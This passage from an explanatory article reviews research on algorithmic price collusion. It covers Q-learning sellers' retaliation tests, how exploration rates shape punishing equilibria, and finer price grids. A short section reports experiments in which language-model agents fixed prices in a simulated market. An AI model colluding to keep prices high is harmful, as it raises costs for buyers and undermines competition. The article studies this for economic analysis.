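The two tests differ because the seller must return to its old policy right after the cut in the one-round test. Under the best plan, the seller can also change how it behaves while its rival retaliates, and can undercut again later. The sellers had never found such plans. As exploration faded, they visited only entries close to their usual prices, and the rest kept their starting values or reflected only a few visits.

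Other tests suggest that the retaliation does not specifically respond to undercutting. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, as it would have done after a price cut. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, so prices were bound to return to their high level after a cut. They also matched the sellers with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until the seller undercut it, and the competitive price forever after. 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it within four rounds.

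Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishing policy may legitimately respond to any departure from the usual prices, including an increase. Their training also differed from the original: it had a fixed length and restarted from random states every 10,000 rounds. When they trained a small sample of five pairs by the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent on average.

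Calvano and colleagues found that sellers lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not using a best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that figure as covering only single price changes in the states that normally occur, which would make it compatible with their own result. On this evidence, the sellers' retaliation makes the most obvious price cut unprofitable, but the high prices survive partly because neither seller has tried a better strategy.

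### Sellers that use language models

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing software. Language models could also set prices, and they don't start from an empty table. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* cites experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues in which language models fixed prices in a similar market.

Those runs lasted 300 rounds, in which a Q-learner from the main experiment of 2020 could update at most 300 of its 3,375 entries and would still choose at random with probability 0.999. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about pricing and competition, and its instructions include the recent prices, so it can respond sensibly to a pair of prices it has never seen.

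A lack of random exploration can't explain a language model's high prices in the same way as a Q-learner's. But establishing what a language model would do in every situation is harder, because it has no table of 225 states to solve. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, some of their tests, including new partners, forced price increases and scripted opponents, would still work for other kinds of algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets whose sellers use different language models. It notes that most research on algorithmic collusion covers only two sellers, although theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more.

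### How exploration changes the outcome

In the pricing experiments, exploration affects which outcome the sellers reach as well as how long they take. Den Boer and colleagues varied β in the two-price game, with 1,000 runs for each value:

| β | Rounds until win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium | Runs that end in a punishing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
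| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

When exploration fades 100 times faster than in the middle row, the sellers almost never learn to punish. Abada and colleagues found more cooperation with less exploration, but the results are compatible because they counted cooperative actions whether or not an equilibrium supported them. Sellers can reach a punishing equilibrium if exploration fades slowly, and can keep charging high prices by mistake if it fades quickly. Neither kind of collusion is likely to last if they explore heavily and never stop.

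Too little exploration doesn't always lead to very high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held training at two million rounds but divided the same price range more finely. The average price was 64 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with 15 prices, 33 per cent with 50, and 23 per cent with 200.

A table for 200 prices has eight million entries, so a seller could visit at most a quarter of them. Den Boer and colleagues put the best price against a rival that chooses at random at about 1.58, which is 24 per cent of the way to the monopoly price. The sellers with 200 prices had probably learned little more than how to respond to a rival that was still exploring.
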